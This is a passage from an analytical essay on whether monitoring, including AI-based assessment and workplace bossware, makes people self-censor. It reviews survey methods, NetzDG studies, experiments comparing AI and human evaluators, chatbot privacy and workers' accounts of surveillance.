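People's accounts of their own behaviour are also unreliable. Penney (2017), in *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, asked internet users how they would respond to hypothetical situations. Respondents could say they would be more careful without having to act on it. Preibusch warns that people who answer privacy surveys have no stake in their answers, so they may rationalise after the event or say what sounds right. He notes that after the Snowden leaks, Facebook reported that users trusted it less but used it just as often.

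Even honest answers can be hard to interpret. In *Social media, expression, and online engagement* (2025), Daruwala surveyed 548 people in the UK, recruited through social media, and found the most self-censorship among those who described themselves as non-political. They may be afraid, or they may have no political opinions they want to post. Participants also held back more from content they thought might incite harm. One of the posts supported a terrorist organisation, and reluctance to engage with that is little loss to public debate. A carefully tested questionnaire, such as the one in *Development and Validation of the Chilling Effects in Media Scale* (2026), makes answers easier to compare but still relies on self-reports.

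One way to get more honest answers is a *list experiment*, which lets people admit to something without revealing it to the interviewer. Researchers divide employees at random into two groups. One group sees four harmless statements, such as "I have worked from home this month", and reports only how many are true. The other sees the same four and a fifth: "I have kept quiet about a problem because software reads our messages". Because the groups are otherwise alike, the difference between their averages estimates how many people the fifth statement applies to:

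share who kept quiet = average count with five statements − average count with four

If the averages are 2.1 and 1.8, about 30 per cent of employees have kept quiet. Researchers can then ask other employees directly whether the fifth statement is true of them. If only 12 per cent say it is, fear is probably keeping many others from admitting it. If 45 per cent do, some may be exaggerating how intimidated they are, perhaps because they dislike the software.

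The method has several weaknesses. An employee for whom all five statements are true reveals this by answering "five", so she may answer "four" instead. The extra statement may change how people count the others. The estimate is imprecise because the four harmless statements add random variation. If 1,000 employees are split evenly into two groups and their counts have a standard deviation of one statement, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points, compared with about 3 for a direct question. The method also can't correct for employees who misremember why they kept quiet.

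Researchers can avoid such mistakes by observing what people do. Stubenvoll and Binder used browser histories, and the Swiss experiment included a search task. These measures cannot show why someone did not search, so they are most useful when researchers randomly vary whether people feel watched. Fear of relatives, politeness and lack of interest should then be equally common in both groups, so researchers count only the difference between the groups as the effect of monitoring. Karpa (2026) found in a survey experiment in Kazakhstan that perceived surveillance discouraged political expression (*Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*).

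Messages that people never write are hard to capture with any behavioural measure. A company could count the drafts its employees delete, but it would have to record what they decided not to send, which would give them another reason for caution.

But surveys can also miss self-censorship. The people most afraid of being watched are probably the least willing to tell a stranger about it, and people who conform without noticing have nothing to report. Errors in both directions may not cancel out, so nobody can correct a figure like 65 per cent just by lowering it.

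Social fears also sometimes overlap with fear of monitoring. Calvert recounts that after the American conservative activist Charlie Kirk was assassinated in September 2025, people called on employers to fire those who had criticised his views or celebrated his death. The threat came from other members of the public, but it worked because they could find the posts and connect them to an employer. Software that searches years of posts in seconds makes that easier. A person who says she fears losing her job rather than surveillance may be describing what she thinks surveillance will lead to.

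Sceptics are right that survey percentages do not measure how much monitoring has suppressed speech. They show how many people feel afraid, but finding out how much of that fear monitoring causes requires comparing people who are monitored with similar people who are not.

### When deterrence is the purpose

Even a large and lasting effect might be worth having if enough of it is what Schauer called benign deterrence. A company that installs a scanner to stop harassment, for example, wants to deter some messages. Governments and schools similarly defend monitoring as a way to prevent violence, fraud and self-harm. If monitoring prevents enough of these harms, the benefit could justify some loss of lawful speech.

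NetzDG again provides some of the best evidence, because researchers have measured its effects on hateful posts and violence. *Combating Online Hate Speech* (Andres and Slivko, 2021) compared Twitter users in Germany with users elsewhere, mainly in Austria, where the law did not apply. All followed a right-wing populist party, either Germany's AfD or Austria's FPÖ. The Perspective software scored their tweets for qualities such as toxicity and profanity. The law reduced the number of original hateful tweets by about 10 per cent, or roughly one insulting tweet per user every two months. Other users retweeted each hateful tweet four times on average, so each one that went unposted meant about five fewer for the audience to see.

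The reduction was limited to tweets about migration and related subjects. A law that deterred hateful posts without making people generally timid should produce this pattern. But Andres and Slivko could not tell whether users had censored themselves, moved to other platforms or had their tweets deleted. They also sampled only people who still had accounts in May 2020, which left out anyone who had quit Twitter or been banned by then. And some of the lost tweets may have been legally protected speech, because an angry but lawful attack on migration policy can receive a high toxicity score.

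Jiménez Durán and colleagues also found that posts became less hateful. To measure the effect offline, they compared parts of Germany that had been more and less exposed to anti-refugee content on social media. For each standard deviation of exposure, the law reduced anti-refugee hate crimes by 1 per cent. If a region with average exposure and a region one standard deviation above it both started with 200 such crimes a year, the more exposed region would end up with about two fewer than the other. The reduction is small, but it matters a great deal to the people who would otherwise have suffered an assault or arson attack.

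Deterring abuse may also encourage other people to speak. A refugee who expects insults under every post has a reason to stay silent unrelated to the state or her employer. Bocconi University's *Moderating Without Censuring*, an account of the same research, suggests that stricter moderation can make a platform feel less hostile, which would explain why more people used the platforms after the law. It reports no major disruption of political discourse but leaves open the long-term effect on self-censorship. If moderation silences some people and encourages others, a full account has to include both.

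On the cost side, The Future of Free Speech's *An Assessment of Social Media Content Removal in France, Germany, and Sweden* examined comments that had disappeared from Facebook and YouTube and found that between 87.5 and 99.7 per cent were legal. The Counter Extremism Project, by contrast, concluded that NetzDG had not pushed platforms into deleting content without first assessing it, citing removal rates of only 21.2 per cent at Facebook and 10.8 per cent at Twitter.

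These findings can both be true, because a platform could reject four out of five complaints and still delete mostly lawful comments in the remaining cases. Platforms and page owners also delete comments for reasons unrelated to the law, such as breaches of their own rules, so the 87.5 to 99.7 per cent does not measure mistakes made under NetzDG. It does not measure self-censorship either, since people had written and posted all of those comments. It does show that users had some reason to think a lawful comment might be deleted. Only a quarter of the pages and channels that The Future of Free Speech examined publicly explained their own moderation practices, so users often had to guess what was safe to post.

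To decide whether monitoring is worth its cost, one has to put the benefits and losses on the same scale. In the simplest form, it is worthwhile when

*D* × *h* > *S* × *v* + *F* × *c*

where *D* is the number of harmful acts it deters and *h* the harm each would have done; *S* is the number of lawful messages people withhold and *v* what each would have been worth to everyone it affected; and *F* is the number of people it wrongly punishes and *c* the cost to each. Suppose a company's scanner deters 10 harassing messages and 300 lawful complaints, and nobody suffers a wrongful punishment. The scanner is worthwhile only if a harassing message does more than 30 times as much harm as the loss of an average complaint.

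That could well be true if most of the complaints are about the office heating. But if one of the 300 would have exposed a manager who harasses his staff in person, losing it could allow more harassment than the scanner prevents. The kind of speech that disappears therefore matters as much as the amount, and existing studies measure the kind least well.

A company could get better evidence by introducing the scanner in randomly chosen departments and comparing them with the rest for at least a year. It should survey employees anonymously about how often they are harassed, because the number of flags will rise once the scanner is running, whether or not behaviour has changed. It should also have independent researchers ask employees which problems they knew about but did not report. Software that detects fraud or signs of self-harm needs the same kind of test, because an alert shows that the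 software found something suspicious, but not that anyone prevented a loss or a death.

The scanner should also have to do better than a less intrusive alternative. NetzDG supports the sceptic's case less than it first seems to, because the law achieved its results by making platforms review posts that users had reported. Its benefits are an argument for a good complaints procedure, and a company that wants software to read every message still has to show what more that would prevent.

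## Whether people are more guarded with a machine than with a person

When a company has software read employees' messages instead of a supervisor, the employees might become more guarded or less. If AI makes people more conformist than older kinds of monitoring did, employees should be more guarded with a program than with a supervisor, perhaps because they can't tell how it will judge them. A sceptic would expect them to be less guarded, because a program can't gossip or think less of anyone.

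Researchers can test this by giving all participants the same task and varying only whether they believe a machine or a person is watching. So far, some results show people being more guarded with a machine, and others show them being less so.

### How job applicants present themselves to AI

*AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, 12 studies about hiring with 13,342 participants. People described themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they expected AI to assess them, which Goergen and colleagues call the AI assessment effect. This is a clear case of anticipatory compliance, because participants emphasized the traits they thought would score well without being asked to.

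For a pilot study, Goergen and colleagues posted two identical openings for an event planner on Upwork, a website for freelancers. One listing stated that AI would assess the applications and the other that a human would. Applicants rated themselves from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical). The 278 usable applications averaged 4.41 under AI assessment and 4.02 under human assessment. Psychologists usually express such a gap as Cohen's *d*:

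*d* = (average under AI − average under a human) ÷ standard deviation

Here *d* was 0.25, which means a randomly chosen applicant to the AI-assessed job would give a more analytical answer than one to the human-assessed job about 57 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. The confidence interval for *d* ran from 0.01 to 0.49. Goergen and colleagues could not guarantee random assignment, and fewer than one in five of the freelancers they invited applied, so analytical people may just have been more willing to apply for a job with an AI assessor.

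In Study 1, Goergen and colleagues asked 513 people to imagine applying to a fictitious college and randomly told them that either an AI or a person would assess how they approached a task. The researchers gave no details of the task, so participants had no reason to think logic would suit it better than instinct. Those expecting AI still said they would approach it more analytically (*d* = 0.44) and less intuitively (*d* = −0.43) than those expecting a person.

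People also try to make a good impression on human assessors, so Study 3 included a group who described themselves without expecting to be assessed. On a seven-point scale, this group averaged 5.42 for analytical thinking, compared with 5.60 among people who expected a human assessor and 5.85 among those who expected AI. Expecting any assessment therefore accounts for 0.18 points of the increase, and expecting AI rather than a human accounts for another 0.25.

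Small shifts can change who gets a job if many applicants are near the cut-off. Goergen and colleagues simulated an employer who accepts only people scoring above 6, and found that 27 per cent of participants would be accepted under AI assessment but not under human assessment. The researchers chose that cut-off themselves, though they found similar patterns with others. Some people would also cross any cut-off by chance, because a person's answers to a questionnaire vary from one attempt to the next.

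The effect also appeared when something real was at stake. In Study 4, 1,789 online workers competed for places in a research pool by ranking eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, from most to least typical of themselves. The ranks of the four analytical attributes add up to 18 if someone favours neither kind, and a lower total means they presented themselves as more analytical. The median total was 18 for people expecting a human assessor and 16 for those expecting an algorithm.

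Goergen and colleagues trace all this to a *lay belief*, an everyday theory about how something works that may be wrong. Participants in Study 1 thought that an AI would put far more weight on analytical qualities than a person would (5.79 against 4.19 on a seven-point scale). To test whether this belief caused the behaviour, the researchers later asked some participants to write down why their expectations about the algorithm might be mistaken. Those participants then described themselves much as people facing a human did. In another experiment, the researchers told participants that it was a mistake to think algorithms cannot process emotion and intuition. These participants presented themselves as slightly *less* analytical than people facing a human did.

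This is better evidence for one part of Penney's theory than the studies of Wikipedia and Google traffic could provide. He argues that people who are unsure what a watcher wants will guess and then conform to the guess. Here the researchers changed what people guessed, and people behaved differently as a result. This also means the direction of the effect can change. People who have spent two years chatting with a sympathetic language model may come to believe that AI rewards warmth, and start performing warmth instead.

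The experiments provide less evidence on whether people become more alike. Goergen and colleagues warn of an increasingly uniform pool of candidates in *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior*, their advice to managers, reprinted by the American Association for Physician Leadership. That is plausible, but the main results concern averages, and a whole group can become more analytical while its members stay as different as before. The answers to exploratory questions in Study 3 are more worrying. People expecting AI assessment also described themselves as less creative, less willing to take risks and less attentive to ethical and social considerations.

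It is also uncertain how strongly real applicants react. Goergen and colleagues surveyed 1,421 people who had just taken a game-based recruitment test run by the company Equalture. People who suspected more strongly that an algorithm was assessing them reported adjusting their behaviour more, but the correlation was only 0.12.

### Working for an AI judge

People may put on an act when they describe themselves to an assessor. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) instead paid 208 online workers in the United States to write captions for 20 photographs of everyday scenes, with a $1 bonus for each caption that ranked in the top 30 per cent for its image. They told about half the workers that a graduate student would judge their captions, and the rest that ChatGPT would.

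Workers writing for ChatGPT produced longer captions than those writing for a person (251 characters on average, against 229) and took less time (85 seconds, against 94). They also pasted text into 20.1 per cent of their captions, compared with 10.4 per cent in the other group. Almog and colleagues treat pasting as a sign of outside help, often from an AI tool.

Whether the work got worse depends on how one counts. ChatGPT and three graduate students each graded all the captions out of 9. ChatGPT gave lower marks to the captions written for ChatGPT (6.05 against 6.32), but the students gave those captions slightly *higher* marks (5.07 against 4.97). The students also liked length, and an extra 100 characters raised their marks by about one point. The 22 additional characters would therefore have earned about 0.22 points, which is more than the actual lead:

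0.10 − 0.22 = −0.12

Among captions of equal length, both sets of graders preferred those written for a human evaluator. Almog and colleagues conclude that people produce more work, but of lower quality, when AI evaluates it. An employer who trusted the students' marks and didn't mind longer captions might be happy with the result.

The workers seem to have been less careful when the machine was evaluating them, and less embarrassed about taking shortcuts, so none of this looks like fear. They also said a high score made them less happy, regardless of the money, when it came from ChatGPT (an average of 4.09 out of 5) than when it came from a person (4.41).

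A second experiment suggests how much a human audience matters. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers sorted items into categories with AI recommendations. When they knew that a human resources specialist could see how far they relied on the AI, they relied on it 14 per cent less and were less accurate. The specialist could also see their accuracy, so the workers were giving up correct answers to avoid looking dependent on a machine. The gap lasted through all 50 rounds, unlike the short-lived reactions in the privacy studies.

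Lower cost is still an obvious reason for employers to choose the machine. Grading every caption with ChatGPT cost Almog and colleagues $11.67 and took a day of programming and running the script, while the three graduate students cost $6,480.

### Resentment and relief

*Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) found a stronger reaction against machines. In the study, 157 students met in groups on Zoom to think up themes for an amusement park. A research assistant monitored some groups, and a participant called "AI Technology Feed", actually an ordinary Zoom account, monitored others. After three minutes the monitor told every group that it wasn't producing enough ideas. The students then worked alone on attractions for their park.

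Students who believed an AI was monitoring them came up with an average of 6.07 attractions, against 8.37 for those monitored by a research assistant. When asked for feedback on the study, 30.9 per cent of the AI group criticised the monitoring, compared with 6.6 per cent of the other group. But the assistant had spoken to the students and left the meeting between visits, while the AI feed sent written messages and stayed throughout. Schlund and Zitek removed those differences in a second experiment with 117 people and found smaller gaps. The AI group averaged 6.18 ideas against 7.74, and 11.7 per cent of them criticised the monitoring, while nobody in the other group did. People monitored by the AI also felt less free to act as they chose.

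Schlund and Zitek interpret both the criticism and the fall in ideas as resistance. They suggest that people think algorithms cannot take context into account, and so feel they must behave in exactly the right way to avoid being misread. They quote a student who tried to be "like a mannequin" during exams monitored by software. That would be self-censorship of movement, and perhaps of odd ideas too. However, the loss of autonomy statistically explained only the criticism, not the fall in ideas. Some of the criticism also has a simpler explanation, which is that it is ruder to complain about a research assistant who has just helped run the study than about a Zoom feed.

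In another of their experiments, 814 people imagined working in telephone sales for a company that analysed samples of their calls. When the purpose was to evaluate them, they expected less autonomy if an algorithm did the analysis than if a person did (2.49 against 2.85 on a seven-point scale). They were also slightly more inclined to quit, though that difference fell just short of statistical significance. Telling people that the analysis was for their own development removed both differences.

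Raveendhran and Fast (2021), in *Humans judge, algorithms nudge*, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They had 117 students choose between two versions of an app that would track them during a test, one fully automated and one in which a human analyst handled the data. About 79 per cent chose the automated version. In a second experiment, 215 business students compared job offers from two companies whose employees wore badges that recorded their social interactions. The students preferred the company where only an algorithm analysed the data, and expected to have more autonomy there and to worry less about what others thought of them.

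The students' app offered feedback, while Schlund and Zitek's AI checked up on people, but this difference in purpose is not enough to reconcile the two sets of results. Raveendhran and Fast tested the effect of purpose directly and found that, among 1,101 employed Americans, the preference for an algorithm persisted even when the company would use the data for personnel decisions (2.91 against 2.59 out of 7 for willingness to accept the badge).

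Differences in what the studies compared may explain more. In Raveendhran and Fast's scenarios, a device always collected the data, and the question was whether a person would also look at it. Removing the person therefore meant one fewer observer. Schlund and Zitek asked people to compare a human judge with a machine judge, so replacing the human also meant losing someone who might understand. Experience probably matters too. Most of Raveendhran and Fast's participants were imagining a badge or a watch, while the students on Zoom had just had an AI interrupt them to criticize their work. None of these explanations fits every result, and the disagreement remains partly unresolved.

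Participants in both teams' studies disliked being monitored at all. When Raveendhran and Fast included a company that did not track its staff, 82 per cent of people liked the situation, compared with 47 per cent under algorithmic tracking and about 41 per cent under a human tracker. People may also accept a tracker without being frank in front of it. A job applicant may prefer an algorithm to a sneering interviewer, for example, but still pretend to be more analytical than she is.

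### Confiding in software

The best evidence that people are less guarded with a machine comes from medicine, where patients often hide embarrassing things. In 2014, Gratch, Lucas and colleagues tested an animated interviewer that asked people about their lives and mental health, in *It's Only a Computer*. They told some participants that the interviewer was fully automated and others that a person in the next room was operating it and could see and hear them. Independently of what they told participants, they also varied whether the interviewer was actually automated or operated by a person.

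In one study, people who believed they were talking to a computer reported less fear of disclosing things about themselves and made less effort to look good. Whether a person or a computer was actually operating the interviewer made no difference to either. This supports the earlier point that belief can matter more than actual observation, though here the belief put people at ease. The study lost a third of its 239 participants, partly because the researchers excluded anyone who afterwards gave the wrong answer about who had been in control, so the result applies to people who accepted what they were told.

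A meta-analysis by Weisband and Kiesler, cited by Gratch and colleagues, found that people reveal more on a computer than in other kinds of assessment, especially about things that are illegal, unethical or shameful. *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* (2025), an overview of research on conversational interfaces, cites a study in which people were more likely to disclose shame to a voice without a body than to an animated character or a human interviewer. It also describes the "machine heuristic", a rule of thumb that machines are more secure and trustworthy than people. Sundar and Kim found that the more strongly people held this belief, the more likely they were to disclose personal information.

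Software can seem more judgmental than a person. TechTarget reports that Raimi and his colleagues showed nearly 2,000 people identical messages between a therapist and a client with depression. Those who thought the therapist was a chatbot found the messages more judgmental and were less willing to disclose things to it. According to Temple University's *Study questions whether chatbots are more judgmental* (2025), the team then interviewed 41 people, who felt that a chatbot without human experience could not really understand or validate anyone. Schlund and Zitek give a similar explanation for why people resist algorithmic monitors. But Raimi's participants were reading about an imaginary client, and people who have to disclose a secret of their own may weigh the choice between a chatbot and a person differently.

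Memory also matters, because a secret cannot resurface later if the machine forgets it. Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, had people chat on two days with either a "friendly stranger" that said it would forget them or a "friendly companion" that said it would remember. When the first conversation was about loneliness, people felt more comfortable with the stranger. When it was about hobbies and favourite films, they felt equally comfortable with both but enjoyed the companion more. People may therefore need to build trust in a chatbot that remembers before they confide in it, as they would with a new acquaintance.

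The promise to forget was not strictly true, because Cox and colleagues kept everyone's messages for debugging and word counts, although they did not read them. Users of commercial chatbots are often in a similar position.

### What people keep from personal chatbots

Many people tell chatbots things they have kept from other people. DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of 1,944 American adults in June 2026 found that 32 per cent of AI users had told a chatbot something they had kept from a friend, parent, colleague, doctor or therapist, as had 56 per cent of self-described enthusiasts. DuckDuckGo has an interest in this result because it promotes its own private chatbot service on the same page, but interviews support the finding. Participants in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots for mental health support, described sharing things they would not tell another person,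 because the chat felt private and free of judgment.

Conversations with chatbots are much less private than they feel. They lack the legal confidentiality of a clinician's notes, and courts can order companies to hand over the chats. Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025) reports that leading AI companies train their models on customers' conversations. Staff also read some of them. *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that a company can keep reviewed chats for up to three years after the user deletes them. In one case, a safety classifier's scores for flagged chats may be kept for seven years. Only Google's Gemini prominently warns users not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see.

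What users tell chatbots has already been used against some of them. Police investigating damage to 17 cars at Missouri State University searched a student's phone with his permission and found that he had asked ChatGPT whether anyone could tell it was him. He pleaded guilty, TechSpot reports. The *Washington Post* counted 12 court cases in two years that cited chatbot logs, according to Malwarebytes' *Your AI chats could be used in court* (2026). Companies also act on what users write. OpenAI banned the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar over her messages to ChatGPT, months before authorities identified her as the shooter in an attack in British Columbia, according to The Star's *AI complicates old Internet privacy risks* (2026).

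People with lawful questions about dangerous subjects lose the most by staying silent, whereas deterring a vandal from asking for advice does little harm and may be a benefit. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) reports that some women who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health feared that the government could subpoena their conversations about abortion, or that the chatbot might flag them. Participants still typed in sensitive details, often because they wanted an answer that fitted their own case. A search engine needs only a few words, but a chatbot gives better advice to someone who explains everything, so users who hold back immediately get worse advice.

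This may be why people's stated concern about privacy does not always match their behaviour. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 82 per cent of respondents rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, above the contents of their email. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), all ten students described leaving sensitive information out of their chats. But in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), eight of the ten people observed completing tasks with a chatbot showed no sign of thinking about privacy and passed on most of the sensitive details in their materials.

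That changed when a panel in the chat window flagged sensitive details in a message. Participants began to remove or disguise those details, and some started leaving them out before the panel could flag them. They made little effort to protect details that the panel had not flagged. The sample is tiny, but the behaviour is consistent with an explanation based on salience, since the reminder came as participants were typing.

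Other users consider who might read a chat when deciding what to ask or which chatbot to use. A woman testing a menstrual health chatbot in *Designing Around Stigma* (2026) asked who would review her messages. She said she could ask anything because the researcher was a woman, and that she would adjust her questions "depending on the gender of the person who sees" them. One participant in *Engagement-Optimized Care* used Anthropic's Claude for almost all conversations about mental health, citing ChatGPT's reputation and a belief that Anthropic protected privacy better. About half of the interviewees in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026) wanted to know who could see their conversations, and one asked for independent proof that companies delete them.

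It is still unclear how much people would withhold if they fully understood what happens to their chats. Only 25 per cent of those DuckDuckGo surveyed knew that law enforcement can subpoena chatbot conversations, so ignorance may explain much of people's candour. But the survey doesn't show whether the people who knew had confided less. Researchers could test this better by explaining the rules to a random half of a chatbot's users and then comparing how many people in each half asked about subjects such as abortion, debt or depression. They would need to count topics without reading the chats, or the study itself would make people more guarded.

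### Who sees the answer, and what follows

A study of soldiers helps separate the fear of being seen from the fear of the consequences. *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms* (Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues, 2017) studied members of the Colorado National Guard who had just returned from a year in Afghanistan. The soldiers answered the same three questions about post-traumatic stress on an official health checklist, on an anonymous version of it and in conversation with an animated interviewer. They reported more symptoms to the interviewer than on either form.

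The official checklist is a form, so soldiers face no interviewer who might show disapproval, but their answers go into their military records, where they may affect future postings and security clearances. Lucas and colleagues cite earlier research in which soldiers who filled in the checklist anonymously reported two to four times as many mental health symptoms as the official results showed. Removing the human audience did little to make soldiers more candid while their answers could still affect their careers. The interviewer's advantage over the anonymous form is less certain, since only 24 soldiers' results were usable and a second, larger study fell short of statistical significance. The interviewer's nods and sympathetic questions may also partly explain that advantage.

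People therefore seem to be candid with a machine when they believe that no person will see what they say and that it will have no consequences. The patients and many chatbot users were in that position, or thought they were. People are guarded when the machine's verdict decides something. Job applicants did not have to worry about a person's disapproval, but they wanted a higher score, so they hid whatever they thought would lower it.

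In their final experiment, Goergen and colleagues told some applicants that AI would handle the early stages and a human would make the final decision. The median ranking total for this group fell halfway between those for a purely human and a purely AI assessor, so applicants still tailored how they presented themselves to the AI, but less than when it was the only assessor. But a human reader also brings back embarrassment, as with the workers who refused useful AI advice in front of a personnel specialist.

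An employee might ask her company's chatbot about depression because she would be ashamed to ask her manager, and stop once she learns that her employer can read the conversation. If she wants to complain about that manager, she worries less about shame than about losing her job. If the software will pass her complaint on, it makes little difference to her that no person reads it first.

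## What monitored workers stop saying

The software an employer buys partly determines whether an employee's complaint gets back to her manager. It may analyse her calls, her location and the questions she types into the company's chatbot, and she often can't tell which of these are monitored.

Showing that workers dislike monitoring is much easier than showing that it silences them. Researchers have often measured how monitoring affects stress and output, but most of the evidence on complaints and union organising comes from individual workers' stories.

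### What workplace systems read and infer

Campaigners call these products *bossware*. *When Bossware Manages Workers* (2025), a report by the American workers' rights group NELP, uses the word both for tools that collect data on what workers do and for tools that help employers make decisions about them.

Employers have long counted keystrokes and mouse movements, and newer products interpret speech. In 2026 Burger King announced headsets with an AI assistant, Patty, that tracks whether cashiers say please and thank you, according to KESQ's *Your boss is watching you* (2026). *AI Is Turbocharging Bosses’ Efforts to Spy on Their Workers* (Arria, 2026) reports that the US Department of Agriculture hired the software company Palantir to build a tool that tracks department employees' return to the office.

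In October 2026 a coalition of research and labour organisations published *Bossware Comes to California*, which draws on the experiences of 25 workers in industries including healthcare, warehousing, software and cleaning. *Are You Sure You’re Not Being Surveilled At Work?* (Lansing, 2026) describes its findings. The report names dozens of products. Some bossware records fingerprints, facial features, eye movements, gait or voice, and some keeps collecting data outside working hours. Víctor Sánchez, whose organisation belongs to the coalition, told Lansing that secretly tracking workers' emotions was among the most frightening practices they had learned about. California passed a law against it in 2026.

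Software that infers anger from a worker's face or voice may mark her as discontented even if she keeps her complaints to herself. Her only defence is to act content, so emotion tracking encourages preference falsification more than silence.

These accounts show what employers can collect. The coalition found bossware widespread across industries, but accounts from 25 workers can't establish what share of employers use each kind. The Associated Press (AP) reported that thousands of employers track workers' whereabouts, productivity and communications (Newsday, *As workplace surveillance grows*, 2026), which could be a small minority of the millions of employers in the United States. A single figure for "monitoring" would also reveal little about speech, because it would count an office that logs when people arrive together with one that reads their messages.

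Fortune's *Your boss's monitoring app didn't just watch you* (2026) reports that researchers studying nine widely used monitoring platforms also logged 121 instances of them sending worker data to outside companies, including Meta. According to Newsday, the data included names and email addresses, and the platforms did not clearly disclose the practice. The researchers' *‘Bossware’ Is Spying on Workers and Sharing Their Data*, from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, describes surveillance at almost every stage of working life, from hiring until after people leave a job. Now that this sharing has been reported, an employee may wonder whether a future employer could see what her current one has collected.

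### Effort, metrics and speech

Monitoring can make people work harder, focus on whatever it measures, or say less. Employers usually hope for the first, but a manager's figures may improve in the same way in all three cases.

Suppose a pharmacist spends 30 minutes with each patient. She sees 16 in an eight-hour day and notices a dangerous combination of medicines for one patient in four. Her clinic starts timing appointments, so she cuts them to 20 minutes. She now sees 24 patients a day, but because she asks fewer questions, she notices a problem for only one in eight. The clinic records a 50 per cent rise in productivity, while the number of problems she catches falls from four a day to three.

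In this invented case, the pharmacist has changed her work to suit the metric but is no more diligent than before. She has not yet censored herself. She would if she realised that the shorter appointments were dangerous and decided not to tell her manager, and nothing on the manager's screen would show that decision.

Real workers have also met targets by doing their jobs worse. Arria recounts a 2015 investigation by the journalist Esther Kaplan, who found UPS delivery drivers speeding, leaving the bulkhead doors of their trucks open and misdelivering packages to meet monitored quotas. At Burger King, the metric is speech itself. A cashier who says "thank you" because the headset monitors it is speaking to meet a machine's standard, as the employee did when she added cheerful remarks about her team.

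Logistics workers in California report stress, pressure to meet quotas and fear of discipline under AI surveillance, according to the Inland Empire Labor and Community Center's *AI Workplace Surveillance*. Fear of discipline is the most likely of these to silence people, but a warehouse worker who fears punishment for being slow can still complain loudly about the quota.

### A pharmacist and her colleagues

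The AP report describes Lannie Duong, a pharmacist who treated patients with chronic conditions such as diabetes and heart disease at a medical clinic. She reviewed their medical histories and blood tests, adjusted their medicines, and often needed an interpreter to talk to them. Duong said her employer tracked the length of her calls and appointments and asked in performance evaluations why she took so long with each patient.

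She felt distrusted and close to hopeless. She went on medical leave and began volunteering with other pharmacists to organise a union. "I spoke up, hoping others would voice their concerns as well," she told the AP, but most did not. She says her employment was terminated after the leave.

Monitoring seems to have made Duong more outspoken, as reactance theory predicts. Her colleagues may have stayed silent because they feared for their jobs, but they may also have been too busy, content with the clinic or opposed to unions. The case is one person's account, and it does not establish why she lost her job.

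Software that times appointments could give her colleagues a reason to keep quiet, even though it does not detect complaints. Nearly everyone has some slow appointments, so a manager who wants to get rid of a troublemaker can search the records for hers and ignore everybody else's. Wilneida Negrón of Coworker, a nonprofit that helps workers organise, told the AP that employers can now build "dossiers" and use them to punish people. If workers believe this, data that an employer collects only to measure productivity can deter them from speaking, because each knows that her file contains something the employer could use against her.

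In another of the AP's cases, the employer did read a worker's writing. Arianna Anaya taught college writing, and her students often wrote about abuse, eating disorders and family trauma. She discovered that an administrator was reading their papers and her comments through the software students used to submit their work. A colleague printed out the comments and criticised her casual tone. A few months later the college did not renew her contract, though she doesn't know exactly why. She said the experience made her "quite paranoid".

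A teacher in that position might well start writing her comments partly for the administrator, which would probably make them stiffer and less useful to a student who had just described a trauma. Anaya did not tell the AP that she had changed her comments in this way. In her case, human readers did the damage, and the software only gave them access. If a language model summarised every teacher's comments, the college could do the same to all of them at little cost.

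Union organising is especially vulnerable to monitoring because it begins with a few people finding out whether their colleagues share a grievance. Employers can already buy software that tries to predict which workers will organise. The coalition paper *Bossware Comes to California* argues that bossware erodes workers' power and makes union busting easier, according to Lansing. That is plausible, but workers' accounts can't show how many organising drives would have begun without bossware. There is even less evidence on whistleblowing, partly because a person who decides not to report something leaves no case for a journalist to investigate.

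### Complying, altering and resisting

Surveys cover more people than these stories do, but they give less direct evidence of what people say. *Algorithmic surveillance and workers’ compliance* (van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden, 2025) reports a three-wave survey of 435 European crowdworkers, who do small online jobs such as labelling photographs. Those who felt more watched by algorithms had less trust, saw less fairness and worried more about privacy. These judgments influenced whether they intended to comply with the surveillance, alter it or resist it.

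The study's main idea is *decontextualization*, which broadly means separating data about people's work from the circumstances that explain it. A clinic would do this if it compared Duong's appointment times with a colleague's without considering that her patients needed interpreters. Where workers perceived more decontextualization, surveillance damaged trust and fairness more but raised privacy concerns less. A bare number such as "34 minutes" reveals less about a person than a full record of what happened in those minutes.

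Workers who expect software to miss the context may also watch their words, as Schlund and Zitek suggested people do when AI monitors them. However, van Zoonen and colleagues asked about intentions towards surveillance, not about what people said or kept to themselves. A worker can comply fully with time tracking while openly complaining about it. Crowdworkers also have few colleagues to talk to, so results from them may not apply to an office. Even with three waves of data, it is hard to be sure that feeling watched came before the distrust.

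### What workplace AI assistants record

An employee who is nervous about complaining might first ask a chatbot how to word the complaint. If her employer provides the chatbot, her question may stay on file long after she decides not to complain.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams, leaves records in two places. One is an audit log, which records when a worker used Copilot and which files Copilot consulted. Microsoft keeps this log for 180 days by default, and an organisation that already has auditing switched on needs no further setup. The log does not contain the text of the exchange, according to Microsoft's guidance.

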